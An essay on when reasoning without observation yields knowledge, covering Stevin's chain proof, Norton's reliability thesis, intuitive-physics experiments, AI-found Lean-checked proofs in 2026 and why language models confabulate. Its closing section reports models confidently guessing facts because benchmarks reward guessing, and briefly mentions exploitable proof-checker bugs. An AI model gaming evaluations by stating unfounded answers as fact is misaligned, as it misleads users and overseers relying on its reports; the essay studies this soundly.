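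We can check this with modern mechanics. Gravity pulls a ball along a slope with a force equal to its weight times the height of the slope divided by its length. If the slopes are 2 meters and 1 meter long, the top is 0.8 meters above the base, and each ball weighs 1 newton, the total pulls are:

Long slope: 4 × 0.8/2 = 1.6 newtons

Short slope: 2 × 0.8/1 = 1.6 newtons

Doubling the length of a slope halves the pull on each ball but makes room for twice as many balls.

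Geometry alone doesn't prove that a loop of chain won't turn forever. Stevin couldn't derive this from a theory of energy either, since physicists established the conservation of energy only in the 1840s. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell thought Stevin would have defended it by saying that weight moves a chain toward some position, where it then stays. People learn this by watching things hang, roll and settle. The chain was one of Mach's favorite examples of instinctive knowledge.

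However, Stevin stated his premise too strongly. Mach points out in *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy* that without friction, a loop that was already turning could keep turning at a steady speed forever. But a loop cannot keep speeding up by itself, or keep turning against resistance. The proof needs only this weaker premise, because an unbalanced loop would start from rest and never stop accelerating. Stevin had less reason to separate the two cases because, according to Van Dyck in *Motion and proportion in Simon Stevin's mechanics*, he believed that impediments are inseparable from motion.

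### A mark of reliability

Norton asks how a reader could recognize a reliable thought experiment. If an oracle's predictions nearly always came true, we could trust it without knowing how it worked. Thought experiments have no such record, as the contradictory pairs about the universe and the rotor show. So any that deserve trust must have a recognizable feature that the others lack.

Norton argues by elimination that this mark is a logical form, by which he means a fixed structure with slots for changeable details. The mark can't be the author's reputation or the circumstances of the time, because people pass a thought experiment from book to book and judge it by the written account. It can't simply be the fact that the thought experiment succeeded, because then every account would need separate certification that it was true. It must therefore be a feature that successful thought experiments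 share. That feature must leave out details that make no difference, such as whether the chest that Einstein imagined being pulled through space is wooden or brass.

A suitable form preserves truth, as deduction does, or likelihood, as good induction does. Norton therefore proposes the reliability thesis, which is that if people can use thought experiments reliably, those experiments are arguments that justify their conclusions, or can be reconstructed as such. The thesis doesn't assume that all knowledge of nature comes from experience. Even if Brown is right that we can perceive laws, this perception sometimes fails, so we would still need a way to tell when it has succeeded.

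Stevin's proof has this kind of form. If the balls didn't balance, the loop would keep moving by itself forever. No loop does that, so the balls balance. Mach suggests replacing the balls with a heavy, flexible cord, which doesn't change the form of the argument.

But a good form doesn't guarantee true premises. Petzoldt's argument about the spinning rings was as orderly as Einstein's argument about the rods, but it failed because a rigid ring would shatter. A reader couldn't discover this by studying the wording. Norton accepts that a good form justifies a conclusion only if the premises are true, so his mark gives readers only part of what they need.

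In *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, Stuart (2020) raises this worry and a second one, that Norton's thesis may be trivial. Norton counts as an argument anything that a present or future logic could evaluate. If logicians can eventually reconstruct every inference, all inferences are arguments by definition, and the thesis tells us very little.

Stuart's main criticism is that the thesis conflicts with Norton's own theory of induction. Norton points out that if one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C, we can infer that other pure samples will too, but if one piece of wax melts at 91 °C, we can't infer the same about all wax. The two inferences have the same form, but pure samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton concludes that inductions get their support from facts about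 their subject and not from a universal form. If so, form can't distinguish reliable inductive thought experiments from unreliable ones.

In Einstein's thought experiment, someone shut inside a chest can't tell whether gravity is pulling everything down or the chest is accelerating upward. Einstein generalized from what this person could observe to all physical phenomena. Norton himself wrote in 1991 that this step requires the case to be typical and the chest to be inessential, and both are claims about nature that nobody can confirm just by reading the story. Stuart adds that Norton's own evidence is also an induction. Norton reconstructed many thought experiments as arguments and inferred that the rest could be reconstructed too, so he needs a fact about thought experiments to justify that inference, just as the induction about bismuth needed a fact about bismuth.

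Stuart would keep Norton's account for deductive thought experiments and judge the inductive ones by the relevant facts. Our verdict on a thought experiment could then change as our knowledge grows, although Norton wanted a mark of reliability that didn't depend on circumstances. The criticism applies even to Stevin's proof. Its steps are deductive, but people accepted its premise that perpetual motion is impossible by induction from long experience. Writing out the form of a thought experiment is an excellent way to find the assumptions it depends on, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

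Brown thinks we can trust intuition without first explaining how it works, just as people trusted their eyes long before anyone knew how light affects the retina. Norton agrees, but the point doesn't answer his objection that we can't tell when a perception of a law has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Brown co-wrote, suggests that we may know some of the conditions for failure, since people who are drunk or inattentive probably won't intuit much of value. But knowing this would not have helped anyone choose between Einstein's disk and Petzoldt's.

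### A trained imagination

Perhaps good thought experiments are reliable because evolution, experience or practice has trained our imagination to match how the world behaves. Mach's instinctive knowledge is one version of this idea. Another comes from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who defines thought experiments as experiments that aim to succeed without being carried out. In his view, a real experiment teaches us partly by supplying new information and partly by making us remember, rearrange and tidy up what we already know. A thought experiment teaches us only in the second way. Sorensen explains our ability to learn this way by Darwinian evolution, though the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics consider the explanation little more than a just-so story. Even if it is right, evolution is unlikely to have prepared our imagination for situations our ancestors never encountered, such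 as disks that spin at more than half the speed of light.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends armchair methods but thinks we should stop talking about intuition. He argues that we judge imagined cases with the same ability we use every day to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Elke Brendel keeps the word "intuition" and traces intuitions partly to our biology and partly to the specialized communities we belong to. For example, a set of all sets seems natural to most people until they study the paradoxes it leads to.

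These accounts, like Nersessian's mental models, can explain successes that are hard to explain with Norton's thesis about discovery. Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020), in *Learning Through Simulation*, argue that we can learn a result by simulating something even when we can't see what the result is based on. This fits the people who tilted the imaginary cups correctly after giving the wrong answer in words. Aronowitz and Lombrozo add that repeating a simulation can make its basis clearer and so lead to a more accurate model.

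Norton replies to all such accounts that pretending to do an experiment doesn't put anyone in contact with the world. If imagination only rearranges what we know, advocates of these accounts have to explain why the rearranging should preserve truth. Psychologists can test how well it does so.

### What people expect of moving objects

People often mispredict how ordinary objects move, which suggests that experience does not always train the imagination well. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and two colleagues gave undergraduates problems about moving objects, such as the path of a ball that shoots out of a curved tube. The ball goes straight because no sideways force acts on it after it leaves the tube. Bascandziev (2020) reports in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments* that, depending on the problem, 47% to 68% of the students answered correctly and 30%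 to 51% said that the object would follow a curve.

McCloskey attributed such mistakes to an intuitive "impetus" theory, in which a moving object contains a force that gradually runs out. Medieval scholars held a similar theory. According to *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, their diagrams show thrown objects flying in a straight line until the impetus is gone, then turning toward the ground. Anyone who watches a thrown stone can see that it doesn't move this way, but their theory seems to have influenced what they drew.

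The impetus theory probably comes from much the same experience as Stevin's premise. Everything we push eventually slows down and stops. From this we conclude correctly that no machine will run forever by itself, but incorrectly that an object needs a force to keep moving. Both beliefs feel natural, so we can't use that feeling to decide which to rely on.

*Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes a newer theory that people made many of the early errors because the tasks were abstract and unrealistic, and that they may understand everyday motion quite well. But many thought experiments are also abstract and unrealistic, so the theory gives us little reason to trust our intuitions about them.

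Bascandziev tested whether one thought experiment could correct another, using 575 American adults recruited online, after excluding 25 others who failed control questions. Participants first answered four problems likely to bring out the impetus theory. In one, a claw on the ceiling of a train moving at a constant 100 miles an hour drops a ball from halfway along the car. The ball lands halfway along the floor because it keeps the train's forward speed, but many people expect it to land farther back. The share of correct answers on the four problems ranged from 49% to 67%. On a question with two options, such as the train problem, people who guessed would be right half the time.

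People then considered four imagined situations in which they could draw on what their own bodies had felt. In one, they had to say whether someone standing at the equator, where the Earth's surface moves east at about 1,000 miles an hour, would feel a push toward the west. Between 67% and 90% answered these four problems correctly, and their average confidence in the basis of their answers was 3.88 on a five-point scale, up from 3.43 earlier. Many people had therefore given inconsistent answers. Finally, everyone tried the first four problems again.

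People who simply worked through the problems hardly improved, averaging 2.37 correct answers out of four before and 2.43 after. Before the middle problems, a second group read a note asking them to consider what their answers implied about the earlier problems. Their average rose from 2.35 to 2.75. A third group read the implication itself, that if nothing pushes you backward, the ground won't slip away beneath you when you jump. Their average rose from 2.23 to 2.61, although only 74% agreed with the statement.

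The improvement of about 0.4 problems is modest, and not all of it came from thinking alone, because the third group was almost told the conclusion. The second group got a strong hint that its earlier answers might need changing, but wasn't told which answers were wrong or why. Its improvement suggests that people already had the experience they needed but hadn't connected it to the train.

*Thought Experiments as an Error Detection and Correction Tool* (2024) reports two experiments of this design with 1,149 participants, one of which may be the 2020 study. The experiments varied how much participants reasoned about the outcomes and whether they imagined forces on their own bodies or on other objects. How much people corrected their beliefs depended on how much they reasoned about the outcomes, and what they imagined also affected the results. This gives some support to both Norton and his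 rivals, because imagination supplied the useful experience, but people generally had to reason from it before they learned anything.

Children can learn from a thought experiment without any feedback. In *Learning from thought experiments in early childhood*, Bascandziev, Brod and colleagues (2025) worked with 70 children aged six to nine. Many children this age think that heavier objects displace more water than larger ones. Some of the children in the study considered an extreme case that reminded them that two solid things can't be in the same place at once. These children did better than a control group, including on problems quite unlike the ones they had practiced.

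Training doesn't seem to remove mistaken intuitions, though. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes a brain-scanning study in which physics students judged electric circuits, some of which matched common misconceptions. Experts viewing the misconception-matching circuits showed more activity than novices in brain regions associated with inhibition. The researchers concluded that experts may still have the misconception and suppress it. If so, an expert's first impression of an unfamiliar scene could still be wrong in the same way as a beginner's.

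### Should we give up thought experiments?

A few critics have wanted to ban some or all thought experiments. The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem is usually read as saying that they can't replace real experiments and have no place in science, or even in science teaching, though the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a scholar who disputes this reading. The entry replies that with such a ban, physics would have lost Galileo's falling bodies and Einstein's elevator. It also notes that some thought experiments can't be performed, because nobody can build a perfectly frictionless slope. Duhem was right that a thought experiment can't replace a measurement, but that is no reason to avoid thought experiments when there is nothing to measure yet.

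The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected to stories about personal identity in which people split in two like amoebas. She argued that such stories leave out so much about the world they happen in that we wouldn't know what to say about them. Her requirement that thought experiments obey the known laws of nature is too strict. Physicists can usefully ask whether stars would have formed if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, because they know which law they have changed and which they have kept. Her complaint about missing background is much harder to answer when the story is about people splitting.

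Daniel Dennett calls many philosophical thought experiments "intuition pumps" and thinks they often rest on faulty common sense. His best-known target is Frank Jackson's story about Mary, who knows every physical fact about color but has never seen any. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that the physical facts leave something out. In Dennett's version, Mary is shown a bright blue banana instead and isn't fooled, because someone who really knew all the physical facts could tell that it was the wrong color.

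The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that common sense has also served physics well. Galileo noticed that a person in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship can't tell whether the ship is moving by watching birds fly or tossing a ball, and Einstein's relativity retains this idea. But this example doesn't make the Mary thought experiment reliable, because the original story hasn't established much if adding a new piece of fruit can reverse our judgment.

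### Four conditions

The successes and failures so far suggest four conditions for a reliable thought experiment: true premises, inspectable steps, robustness and an independent check. Two are necessary, and the others only help.

The condition of true premises requires everything the conclusion depends on to hold in the imagined situation, not just in familiar ones. Mach's version of Stevin's premise holds even on a frictionless slope. But Szilard assumed that a partition stays where someone puts it, which is true of a door but not of a partition light enough for one molecule to push. The condition is necessary because a false premise can lead to a true conclusion only by luck, as it did for either Aristotle or Archytas. Stevin's overstatement about perpetual motion did no harm because his proof didn't need it.

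A thought experiment has inspectable steps if other people can follow how each step leads to the next. Norton writes out Einstein's argument about the disk in six statements, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can see that it depends on rods shrinking along the rim but not across it. Someone who just pictures the ball landing toward the back of the train has no steps to inspect. Inspectable steps help a great deal, but they aren't necessary, since the people who tilted the cups were right without being able to say why. The process must lead from truths to truths, or at least to likely truths, whether or not anyone can see how.

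A thought experiment is robust if its result stays the same when irrelevant details change. Stevin's argument still works if the slopes are 3 meters and 1 meter long, so that six balls balance two, or if a cord replaces the balls. The argument about the infinite rotor isn't robust, because the lift at the end depends on how quickly we slow the rotor as we widen it. Robustness is necessary because knowledge requires a process that is reliable on questions of the same kind. If changing an irrelevant detail changes the answer, the process must be wrong in some of those cases.

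Changing a thought experiment's irrelevant details to see whether its conclusion holds is much better at exposing a faulty thought experiment than at showing that one is reliable. People make the impetus mistake in one problem after another, and Galileo's argument about two weights tied together gives the same answer for any pair, even though the same reasoning fails for charged bodies. We also have to know which details are irrelevant, and it took experiments to show that a falling ball's material is one of them.

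An independent check is anything outside the original reasoning that could catch an error, such as a measurement, a different method of calculation, a checker or a critic with other knowledge. Galileo's claim that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate had several such checks, since Newton's pendulum experiments or the MICROSCOPE satellite could have contradicted it. The Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argument had no decisive check for almost thirty years. Its premises seemed true, its steps could be inspected, and changing its details didn't affect the conclusion, yet one of its assumptions was false.

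Checking a thought experiment's conclusion isn't strictly necessary, because someone who reasons well from true premises already has knowledge. A check matters most when we aren't sure of the premises. But a second opinion is useful only if it is unlikely to share the first one's mistake. For example, many of McCloskey's students and many of Bascandziev's online volunteers got similar questions wrong in the same way, some forty years apart.

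## What has AI come to know by reasoning alone?

In late 2026, AI models settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The models couldn't have recalled the answers, because nobody knew them, and they didn't need new observations, because the answers follow from the axioms of mathematics. These are therefore the clearest cases of an AI learning something by reasoning, though people helped much more with some problems than with others.

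### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula estimates how many there are below any number x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is about 38,000 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another and encodes the positions of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so these checks couldn't rule out an exception farther out.

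On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the work from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to a situation where the ideas might work together. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge's expert directions therefore gave Claude a good deal of new data during the work, but neither of them had to observe anything in the physical world.

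Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

### How Lean checks a proof

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we define an even number as twice some whole number. If a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2(j + k), which is also twice a whole number. To prove this in Lean, the writer must supply the number j + k and justify the equation with a rule of arithmetic that Lean has already accepted. If the writer supplied j + k + 1 instead, the two sides of the equation wouldn't be equal and Lean would reject the proof.

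Lean reduces long proofs to steps about this small, and a program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the kernel is the small part of Lean that users have to trust, and that every proof must pass it. Checking a proof this way doesn't require finding it or understanding why it works. If the kernel is sound, any theorem it accepts follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

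People still have to check which axioms the proof uses, since a writer could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets us pick a member of any nonempty collection, and the last lets us treat things we have declared equivalent as one thing.

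People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might reasonably write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. That statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

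For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is small. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. It fits on two lines and is almost the same as the ordinary version. Other statements are much harder to check. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The formal statement of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it, because a careless definition would probably have made the theorem false.

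Finally, the kernel itself may have bugs. AI agents are good at finding them, and in August 2026 Lean's developers had to publish two reports on flaws in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one remedy, a new checker called con-leche. Claude wrote the checker and a proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent, so some trust in both is still necessary. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

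The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work using the instructions in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that con-leche needed less than four minutes on 64 processor threads.

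### Seventeen million chances to be wrong

Suppose a very careful writer produced 17 million lines without a checker, and each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error. The chance that the whole proof was flawless would be:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^17,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁷, or about 4 in 100 million

The writer could make only about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of a flawless proof. A shorter proof could tolerate a higher error rate. On November 25, researchers at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted. At one error per million lines, a proof of that length would have a 93% chance of being flawless.

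Real errors aren't independent, because a writer who misunderstands a definition will misuse it repeatedly. If errors always came in batches of 17, the 17 errors we expect on average would make up one batch, and the chance of having none would be e⁻¹, or about 37%. Many errors are also easy to repair. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians' proofs often contain small mistakes, and most of those theorems are true anyway. So we can't use the calculation to work out how likely the hypothesis was to be false. But nobody could reasonably have relied on such a long argument without checking it.

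Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the same result. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours.

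### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. We have n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true." We must decide whether all the conditions can hold together. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some fixed c greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.4, for example, every ten extra statements would multiply that minimum by 16.

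On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Leaving out less important factors, it is:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n corresponds to c, and it shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be a lower limit. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, the fraction is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

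The method is of no practical use once its constants are included. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ statements and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Timing the method on every computer in the world would therefore show no improvement over brute force, so only a proof could show that the hypothesis is false.

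People seem to have helped very little with Anthropic's version. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core method on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input." Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. (The absence of human input doesn't rule out the use of a program interpreter or a proof checker.)

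Both companies produced Lean proofs. OpenAI's proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, but Szeider confirmed that the formal statement is correct and still refutes the hypothesis. AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, and other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed proof, according to the company's paper as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Copies of a model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so this comparison is a weaker safeguard than the Lean kernel's check of the proof's steps. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that people could study, which is a better safeguard than the comparison.

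Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Fortnow points out that these problems may still be hard, even though those results have lost their support. He also notes that the new method gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many statements.

### Unique games and invariant subspaces

In a unique game, we must assign one of several colors to each point in a network. Every link has a rule under which the color at one end determines the color at the other. We can easily tell whether a perfect coloring exists, because choosing a color for one point determines the colors of all the points connected to it. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard to distinguish networks in which we can satisfy nearly all the rules from those in which we can satisfy hardly any. His conjecture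 implies that for many practical problems, no fast method can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard one, unless P equals NP (that is, unless every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve).

OpenAI published a proof of Khot's conjecture on October 6, with a version in Lean. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that no human seemed to have understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for many years. In messages quoted on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that many of its citations were irrelevant. But she also said it introduced "a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical construction unlike those people had been trying to use. This makes it hard to explain the proof as a rearrangement of something in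 the training text, except in the broad sense that every proof rearranges its axioms.

The invariant subspace problem has a much shorter solution. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, similarly keeps some smaller part of the space within itself when it acts on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that constructs an operator with no such part, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and proof checkers accepted a formal version.

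A mathematician can read five pages, but Rubinstein's guide for the Riemann hypothesis, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. De Toffoli and Duede consider a proof like this an empty triumph, because they think a proof should give people insight they can share. Mathematicians want that insight, and sometimes they get it later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have explained an earlier AI proof of a weaker result. But on the reliabilist definition of knowledge used here, someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the checks already knows that it is true, though they don't yet know why.

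### How often do the models succeed?

We can learn little from famous successes about how often a model succeeds, because companies have less reason to announce their failures. OpenAI's October release is more informative. It contained 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Even counting partial progress as success, the model succeeded on about 9% of them.

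A model's reliability depends on what share of the proofs it puts forward are correct, not on how many problems it solves. A mathematician who solves one problem in ten and admits defeat on the rest is very reliable. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. That is only 0.4%, but other errors may take longer to find. It would be more useful to know how often the model wrote a convincing but false proof for the other 3,600 or so problems, but we can't learn that from a collection of successes.

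About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. But Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

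### Is a checker's verdict new data?

A checker's verdict counts as new data here if the model receives it while still working. One reason is that the model usually doesn't know whether the checker will accept a draft until it gets the verdict, and an error message also shows it where to look. Another is that the verdict depends on a physical machine, and we trust such machines partly because of experience. De Toffoli and Duede say that proofs are special because anyone can in principle check them without trusting anybody else, but a model that accepts a checker's verdict relies on the checker.

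On the other hand, the proof and the rules of logic completely determine a sound checker's verdict, so by Shannon's measure the verdict carries no more information than the factors of 8051 did. With enough time, a model could apply the same rules in its own chain of thought and reach the same verdict. A model that uses the checker observes nothing about the world, just like a student who checks a long multiplication with a calculator.

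Both arguments are right, because they answer different questions. A model that found its proof only after a checker rejected a thousand attempts did not, strictly speaking, find it by reasoning alone, because its own thinking was not accurate enough. But the checker gave it no information that it couldn't have worked out by thinking further, whereas no amount of thinking would show how a coin in the next room had landed. The checker's verdict can still carry a lot of V-information for a reasoner who can't do the checking.

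A checker's verdict that arrives only after the proof is finished can't have helped the model find the proof, but it does affect whether the result counts as knowledge. A model might gain knowledge from a five-page proof without a checker, but if it wrote 17 million lines without one and they all happened to be correct, it would have been extraordinarily lucky. A process that includes the checker is reliable even when the model often makes mistakes, because the checker rejects them. For the longest of these proofs, then, it is more accurate to say that the model and the checker produced knowledge together than that the model did so alone.

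### Where the axioms stop

These proofs have greatly extended what reasoning can derive from existing knowledge, and have corrected some experts' hunches. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the fastest possible way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers would take a number of steps that grows roughly as n². In November, OpenAI proved that the correct exponent is 9/4. Confidence about such questions often rests on past failures to find a faster method. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a note written two years earlier gives reasons to believe that certain problems have no faster solution. The first is that many people have looked for one without success, a reason described there as "not mathematical evidence".

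But the models haven't changed which questions can be answered by reasoning from premises and which require observation. All these answers already followed from axioms. In September, OpenAI also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations engineers use to describe moving fluids. A theorem about those equations applies to them with certainty. Whether it applies to the water in a pipe depends on how well the equations describe water, which consists of separate molecules, and we can learn that only by measurement. Galileo's argument about the tied balls had the same limit.

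The proofs also don't show that a model reasons reliably about the world. Formal mathematics meets the conditions for a good thought experiment unusually well. The premises are explicit, anyone can inspect the steps, and a checker can reject a bad step within minutes. Empirical questions usually have none of these advantages. The relevant premises may be out of date or missing, so a model can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

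Mowshowitz describes one such case, in which someone asked Claude how likely it was that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would appear within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters also did poorly. A week before Alpöge's announcement, they still expected a proof in about 2035. Claude had no good reason to be so sure, though one bad forecast doesn't prove that a model is generally unreliable. Claude later recognized that its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

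## When does a model's reasoning end in confident confabulation?

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models confabulate confidently both because developers train them to imitate text and because they then test them in ways that reward guessing.

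### Facts that follow no pattern

A language model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't learn birthdays that way, because nothing about a person's name or career reveals the date. If the date never appeared in its training text, the model can't work it out, however long it reasons. But that text contains many sentences that state someone's birthday and far fewer in which the writer admits to not knowing it. A model that imitates such text will therefore state a birthday even when it has never seen the correct one.

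Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with judging. Imagine mixing true statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors, and sorting them by how probable the model finds each one. Apart from some corrections, which are often small:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

A model that misclassifies 10% of the statements will therefore make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes. One of the corrections depends on how well calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Training on text tends to make a model calibrated, at least in a simple sense, because if it weren't, a small adjustment to its probabilities would improve its predictions.

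We can estimate a model's minimum error rate on facts without a pattern by counting how many of them appear only once in the training text. The idea comes from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only members of their species in her notebook. Turing's method gives about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded.

Now suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. With N for the number of statements and δ for the model's miscalibration, the bound is:

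error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. If the model is well calibrated, so that δ is close to zero, at least 18% of its statements about birthdays will almost certainly be wrong. The number of birthdays mentioned once indicates how often other people will come up whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model doesn't have to get the birthdays mentioned once wrong, since it could memorize all of them.

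The bound applies to a model that has only learned to imitate text, and even then confabulation isn't strictly unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator could avoid confabulating by saying "I don't know" to any question these can't answer. Such a program would, however, imitate human writing very poorly.

We also have to be careful about what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that belongs to the range of documents the training text comes from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it had correctly deduced it. The 2025 version avoids this problem by counting only plausible falsehoods as errors.

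Reasoning can prevent errors when the question contains everything the model needs. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Why models keep guessing

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers train it further to make it more useful. This training could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage that answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave it no credit and the other gave only partial credit. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits what it doesn't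 know.

One proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% confident would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 95% confident would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so it should answer.

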